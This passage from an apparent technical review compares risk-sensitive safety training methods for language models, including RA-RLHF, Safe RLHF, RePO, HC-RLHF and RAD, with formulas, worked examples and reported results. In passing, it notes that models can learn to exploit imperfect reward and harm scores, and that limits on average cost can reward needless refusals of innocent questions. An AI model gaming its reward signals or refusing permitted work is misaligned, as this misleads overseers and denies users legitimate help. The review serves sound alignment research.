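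The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which cover only Safe-RLHF, are similar. Each of the 28 Llama scores is 0.11 to 0.13 higher than the corresponding Pythia-70M score. Before this training, Llama scores −2.70 and Pythia −2.83, although Meta had already trained this Llama model to refuse harmful requests.

The conditioned model's scores don't follow a constant shift, and an error in preparing the tables might explain the rest. The authors have released their code, so others could rerun the experiments. Until someone does, the appendix is not independent evidence that the results hold for larger models, and the Pythia-70M results are also tentative.

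### One conditioned model or several separate ones

With that caution, the single conditioned model seems to do about as well as separate models. The table compares Pythia-70M variants at a test level of 0.2, which the conditioned model never saw in training:

| Method | Toxicity | Reviews | Safe-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.2 | −0.104 | 0.68 | 8.58 |
| Best of five RA-RLHF models trained at other levels | −0.105 | 0.66 | 8.48 |
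| Blend of the RA-RLHF models trained at 0.1 and 0.3 | −0.138 | 0.58 | 7.20 |
| Conditioned model | −0.105 | 0.67 | 8.54 |
| Conditioned model with a single adapter | −0.132 | 0.60 | 7.34 |
| Untrained model with α in the prompt | −0.390 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

Liu and colleagues report that the conditioned model beats the best of five in most cases. Across three tasks and four test levels, it is ahead in seven cases, tied in three and behind in two. The largest difference is 0.06, on Safe-RLHF, where the standard deviations are around 0.2, so their results are practically equal.

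The single-adapter version is the best test of whether the input α has any effect. With only one adapter, the mixing weight is always 1, so the model behaves the same at every risk level. Its lower scores suggest that conditioning on α helps, although it also has only a fifth as many trainable parameters as the five-adapter version. Testing five adapters with a fixed α would separate the effect of conditioning from that of parameter count. Going from 5 adapters to 16 improved the Safe-RLHF average by 0.39%, and 32 adapters did slightly worse than 5.

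Another experiment kept the test level at 0.2 and changed only the α given to the model as input. As α rose from 0.16 to 0.46, the Safe-RLHF score fell from 8.55 to 6.12 and the toxicity score from −0.105 to −0.156. The model's worst outputs therefore do get worse when a user raises α.

The blend in the table averages the two models' scores for the next token. This favors tokens that are reasonably likely under both models, and it can't easily recover an answer that is unlikely under both. Suppose one model gives a refusal 98% of the time, the other gives a harmful answer 98% of the time, and both give a balanced answer 1% of the time. Blending the probabilities of whole answers in the same way, with equal shares, gives the balanced answer only 4.8%.

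Liu and colleagues also had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, grade the answers for safety from 0 to 10. RA-RLHF models trained at the exact test level won between 49.3% and 56.4% of comparisons with the conditioned model, and more than half in 11 of 12 cases. The best of five won between 41.5% and 50.8%. The judge's scores are useful because training didn't optimize them. But the judge also graded movie reviews for safety, and a negative review isn't unsafe. Liu and colleagues don't say how they counted ties or whether the judge graded typical completions or only the worst.

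Liu and colleagues also trained their own algorithm at one level at a time, and it beat RA-RLHF in most cases. They suggest this is because a learned threshold works better than sorting a batch, but there are other possible reasons. In the appendix, they report only that they ran the official RA-RLHF code with its default settings, so the baseline may have trained on pooled tails while the test measures per-prompt ones. Their method also had 32 completions per prompt to learn from, and may have had many more samples in total. A fair comparison would give both methods the same samples and the same kind of tail.

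### Setting α in practice

The authors list two main limitations. First, their scores come from reward and harm models, which are imperfect substitutes for human judgment and which the language model can learn to exploit during training. They leave human evaluation to future work, and suggest asking people to score a set of answers to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. Second, they offer no rule for choosing α, a problem they attribute to CVaR itself.

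With a conditioned model, a developer can look for a good value of α without retraining, by sampling the same prompts at several levels and comparing the worst outputs, the average score and the helpfulness of the answers. If strict settings have no drawback, as on the toxicity task, the developer can fix α at the lowest level that training covered.

The number of samples limits how low the risk level α can be. With 32 completions per prompt, α = 0.1 leaves about three in the tail, and α = 0.01 would leave less than one.

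Letting users choose α also creates a risk of misuse, since anyone who can raise α can make the model less cautious. For medical, legal and emergency uses, Liu and colleagues recommend restricting users to a tested range, logging their choices, and keeping separate safety filters and human oversight.

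## Limiting the tail of a separate harm score

RA-RLHF gives each rollout a single score. If that score measures only toxicity, training doesn't favor a useful harmless answer over a useless one. Liu and colleagues' method had the same limitation when it used a harm score as the whole reward. An alternative is to use two models, a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm, and to maximize the reward subject to a limit on the cost. A higher cost means more harm, so the tail is the fraction α of outputs with the highest costs.

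### Safe RLHF and its limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to language models. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The workers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

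The annotators also labeled each answer safe or unsafe, and the cost model learns from these labels to give unsafe answers positive costs and safe ones negative costs. Zero therefore marks the boundary between the two. If the model were trained only on comparisons, the zero point would be arbitrary.

Ideally, no answer would have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead:

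$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

The constant *d* sets a safety margin. To enforce the limit, the algorithm uses a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which acts as a price on harm:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c] + d\big)$$

PPO updates the model with λ fixed, then the algorithm raises λ if the average harm score is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, estimates the average harm score with a moving average and updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive.

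Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 4 and a harm score of 3, and a refusal has a reward of −1 and a harm score of −3. At λ = 0.5, the answer is worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and the refusal is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. At λ = 1, the answer is worth 1 and the refusal is worth 2, so training now favors the refusal.

After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of Alpaca-7B's answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings of the model's helpfulness rose by 364 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. The limit on the harm score doesn't account for all of the improvement, because from the second round the team also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

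### Safe answers can offset harmful ones

A limit on average cost has the same weakness as average reward, because safe answers can offset harmful ones. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation". In their example, two answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

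They also trained a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Limiting the average cost during training did not make it safer. This is expected, because the multiplier λ falls whenever the average cost meets the limit.

Their remedy, RePO, replaces the cost *c* with (*c*)₊, which is zero for every safe answer, so extra safety in one answer can't pay for harm in another. They tested it on two models, using Safe RLHF's public cost model to judge the answers:

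| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe answers | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has an average harm score well below a limit of zero, yet 23% of its answers are unsafe. On a different set of prompts, GPT-4 also found RePO safer, but it rated only 72% of answers from the Alpaca model trained with RePO and 69% of those from the Llama model as safe.

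RePO's penalty also controls CVaR. For costs, the Rockafellar–Uryasev form is a minimum over thresholds, so any threshold gives an upper bound. A threshold of zero gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(c)_+\big]$$

If (*c*)₊ averages 0.2, the worst tenth of answers has an average cost of at most 2.

### What the high-confidence test bounds

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness of Safe RLHF. A model can appear to meet the limit because of a lucky sample, so their method, HC-RLHF, tests the trained model on prompts held back from training. From the costs of *m* answers, the test computes

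$$U = \bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

where *c̄* is the average cost, *s* is the standard deviation, and *t* comes from Student's t-distribution. With the paper's failure probability of δ = 0.1, the true average cost is below *U* at least 90% of the time. If *U* is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

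The test bounds the average harm score over all prompts and answers, but not the tail. Suppose 95% of a model's answers have a harm score of −10 and 5% have a harm score of +10. The average is −9 and the standard deviation is 4.4, so with the paper's 4,000 test prompts *U* is about −8.9. The model passes a limit of zero, although its CVaR at α = 0.05 is +10. More test prompts would only bring *U* closer to −9.

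HC-RLHF's training stage takes some account of spread. It requires the average harm score plus *K* standard deviations to be within the limit, which makes the model more likely to pass the later safety test. With the published settings, *K* is about 0.5 if a batch means all 128 answers from the four GPUs. For any distribution, the average of the worst fraction α is at most √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations above the mean. Meeting the requirement with a *K* of 0.5 therefore guarantees only that the average of the worst 80% of answers is within the limit. The same guarantee for the worst 10% would take a *K* of 3.

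The guarantee assumes that the average test cost is approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of answers, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. It also applies only to the cost model's scores, not to harm itself. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's safe and unsafe labels, so training did not tie their threshold of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

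In a test of the guarantee, HC-RLHF was run 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training prompts per run, and none of the resulting models exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, all 30 models would stay within the limit about 4% of the time. But every model also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject a model that exceeded the limit. In another experiment, with one run per limit on Llama 3.2 3B, both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12.

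GPT-4o-mini compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts:

| Model | Question | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The harmlessness results favor HC-RLHF, but with only 100 prompts the margins are close to what chance could produce.

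### Stochastic dominance and spectral risk measures

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, presents Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method meant to control the whole distribution of harm scores. One distribution has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if each of its quantiles is at least as high or, equivalently, if it is at least as likely to exceed any given value. Since higher scores mean more harm, RAD aims to make the reference model's scores dominate those of the trained model.

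The table shows three models that each produce four equally likely costs:

| Model | Lowest cost | Second | Third | Highest cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −4 | −1 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Model C | −6 | −2 | 2 | 3 | −0.75 |
| Model D | −9 | −8 | −5 | 8 | −3.5 |

The reference model's harm scores dominate model C's, because C is no worse at any level, but they don't dominate model D's. D has by far the lowest average harm score, but its worst answer is more harmful than the reference model's.

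A *spectral risk measure* is a weighted average of the quantiles:

$$\rho_w(c) = \int_0^1 w(q)\,Q(q)\,dq$$

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of *Q*(*q*), the cost at quantile *q*. The weights *w*(*q*) must be non-negative, integrate to 1, and never decrease as the cost rises. Equal weights give the mean. CVaR sets the weight to 1/α for the worst fraction α of outcomes and to zero for the rest. Linear weights, *w*(*q*) = 2*q*, include every outcome but give more weight to worse ones. If the costs are the ten integers from −6 to 3, the mean is −1.5, the linear measure is 0.15, and CVaR at α = 0.3 is 2. A single quantile is not a spectral risk measure, because its weight drops to zero above that quantile.

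If the reference model's costs dominate the trained model's, every quantile of the trained model's costs is at least as low as the reference model's. The trained model is then no worse on any of these measures, because none of them gives a quantile negative weight. A developer could therefore promise a CVaR no higher than the reference model's at every α, without choosing a particular α.

### What RAD actually requires

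RAD's training constraint is weaker than dominance. It adds up the improvements over the reference model and requires the total to reach a target κ:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)_+\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

Because of the subscript plus sign, any level at which the trained model is worse counts as zero improvement. Model D's improvements are 5, 7, 7 and 0, which average 4.75 with equal weights. Model C's are 2, 1, 0 and 2, which average 1.25. If κ = 4, D satisfies the constraint even though its worst answer is more harmful than before, while C fails it despite being no worse at any level.

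With equal weights, RAD's constraint is even easier to satisfy than a limit on the average. D's average cost falls by only 4, because the average includes the increase in cost at the top, which RAD's sum ignores. Similarly, requiring CVaR to fall by κ would be at least as strict as RAD's constraint with CVaR weights. The CVaR weights do help in this example. At α = 0.25, only the highest cost counts, so D's improvement is zero and C's is 2.

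RAD therefore guarantees that the chosen risk measure will fall by at least κ only if the trained model is no worse than the reference at every level with a positive weight. Otherwise, deteriorations at some levels can cancel part or all of the improvement. Chittepu and colleagues write that these deteriorations typically approach zero by the end of training, but their tables give only the net difference between improvements and deteriorations.

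### How RAD enforces the constraint

RAD also uses a multiplier λ, which rises while the total improvement is below κ. Each update has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers per prompt, and the program scores them for reward and cost.
2. The program pools and sorts the costs to estimate the quantiles, then compares them with those of the reference model.
3. Each answer receives a bonus for low cost, in addition to its reward and KL penalty.
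4. The ordinary policy gradient updates the model, using the other answer to the same prompt as the baseline.

The bonus is

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,\mathbf{1}\{c \le q_i\}$$

where *q*ᵢ is the trained model's cost at level *i*, and *g*ᵢ measures how much the total improvement would grow if that cost fell slightly. With four equally weighted levels, all better than the reference, each *g*ᵢ is 1/4. The least harmful of the four answers gets a bonus of λ and the most harmful gets λ/4. With CVaR weights, only levels in the tail count, so making an already safe answer safer earns nothing.

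To calculate *g*ᵢ, the method treats the total improvement as an *optimal transport* problem, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the lowest total penalty for moving probability. Sorting would give the total directly, but the formula has a corner where the two models are equal, which is where training starts. A small entropy term smooths the corner, and Sinkhorn iteration, a standard procedure, solves the smoothed problem.

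Apart from this slight smoothing, *g*ᵢ is zero wherever the trained model is worse than the reference. If the whole weighted tail became worse than the reference, the bonus would vanish just when it was needed, much as the CVaR gradient vanishes behind a tail barrier. The results below suggest that this didn't happen in the paper's CVaR runs.

The bonus also depends on an answer's rank, not on how harmful it is. The exact derivative of a quantile includes the probability density at that point, which is unknown and which RAD leaves out. RAD therefore treats an answer far above the highest quantile like one just above it, whereas the CVaR gradient weights each bad answer by its distance from the threshold.

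### RAD's results

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with reward and cost models trained on *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. The team trained each version with three random seeds and set κ to 10. The reference model's average cost was about zero, so they gave Safe RLHF a cost limit of −10. The table shows the share of answers the cost model classified as safe, and the results when GPT-4o-mini compared answers with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

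| Method | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF / tie / more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55% | 11.5% / 20.4% / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | not applicable |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, single quantile | 88% ± 10 | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, linear | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| RAD, power | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
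| RAD, exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% ± 0 | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |
| RAD, CVaR of the worst 10% | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |

(Power, exponential and Wang weights rise smoothly toward the highest costs.)

The paper says that RAD models consistently produce more safe answers than the baselines, but two of the seven versions produced fewer than Safe RLHF. RAD also replaces PPO with a simpler algorithm, so the version with equal weights is a useful control. It did about as well as Safe RLHF, which suggests that the other versions' gains come from their emphasis on the tail.

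The CVaR version showed the expected trade-off. It reduced the fine-tuned model's average harm score by 8% less than Safe RLHF did, but reduced the CVaR of that score by about 68% more (calculated from the differences between models reported in the paper). Its answers also won less often than Safe RLHF's when the trained reward model scored them, so the safer tail came with some loss of helpfulness. The power, exponential and Wang versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, the CVaR version's lead was smaller than the spread between seeds, while the power and exponential versions had clearer leads.

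### One score or two

None of these papers compares its method with RA-RLHF, but their requirements and guarantees differ in clear ways:

| Method | Models needed besides the one in training | What it controls | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF | Reference model and one classifier, plus a small value head | Worst fraction of a single score | None |
| Safe RLHF | Reference, reward and cost models, plus critics | Average cost | None |
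| HC-RLHF | Reference, reward and cost models | Average cost | Average within the limit with probability 1 − δ, if prompts don't change |
| RAD | Reference, reward and cost models | Total improvement over the reference model's costs | Lower spectral risk, if no weighted level gets worse |

RA-RLHF is the easiest to set up for toxicity because public classifiers already exist. A separate harm score requires two sets of preference labels, although developers can now reuse public ones. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for the memory and computation its three trained models require. RAD reduces these requirements by dropping the critic, and ran on two A100 GPUs, while Safe RLHF needed four. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off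 between reward and harm score while the model generates text.

A separate harm score matters most for answers that are harmless but useless. If RA-RLHF ranks outputs by toxicity alone, a polite non-answer scores well and stays out of the tail, so only the KL penalty and the starting model discourage it. With two scores, the non-answer meets the harm limit but earns little reward, so training still favors a helpful answer that is just as safe.

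A limit on average cost can encourage needless refusals. If refusing an innocent question lowers its cost from −5 to −12, the average falls, and the model can give a harmful answer to another question without exceeding the limit. A limit on CVaR removes this incentive because neither cost is in the tail. The HC-RLHF and RAD papers judge helpfulness with reward models and GPT-4o-mini, but they don't report how often their models refuse innocent questions.

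HC-RLHF offers the only statistical guarantee, but it covers only the average. RAD can target the tail, and its authors measured the results on held-out prompts, but the algorithm has no safety test that a model must pass. A developer could combine the two aims by changing what HC-RLHF's test averages. For a threshold η chosen before the test, the Rockafellar–Uryasev form gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c) \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}(c-\eta)_+\Big]$$

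The right side is an ordinary average, so the same t-test can bound it. For the model with 5% of its answers at +10, η = −1 and α = 0.05 give an upper bound of about 11, so it would fail this test despite easily passing HC-RLHF's. However, this test is noisier. In this example, the quantity being averaged has a standard deviation 11 times that of the cost itself, so an equally precise test would need about 120 times as many prompts.
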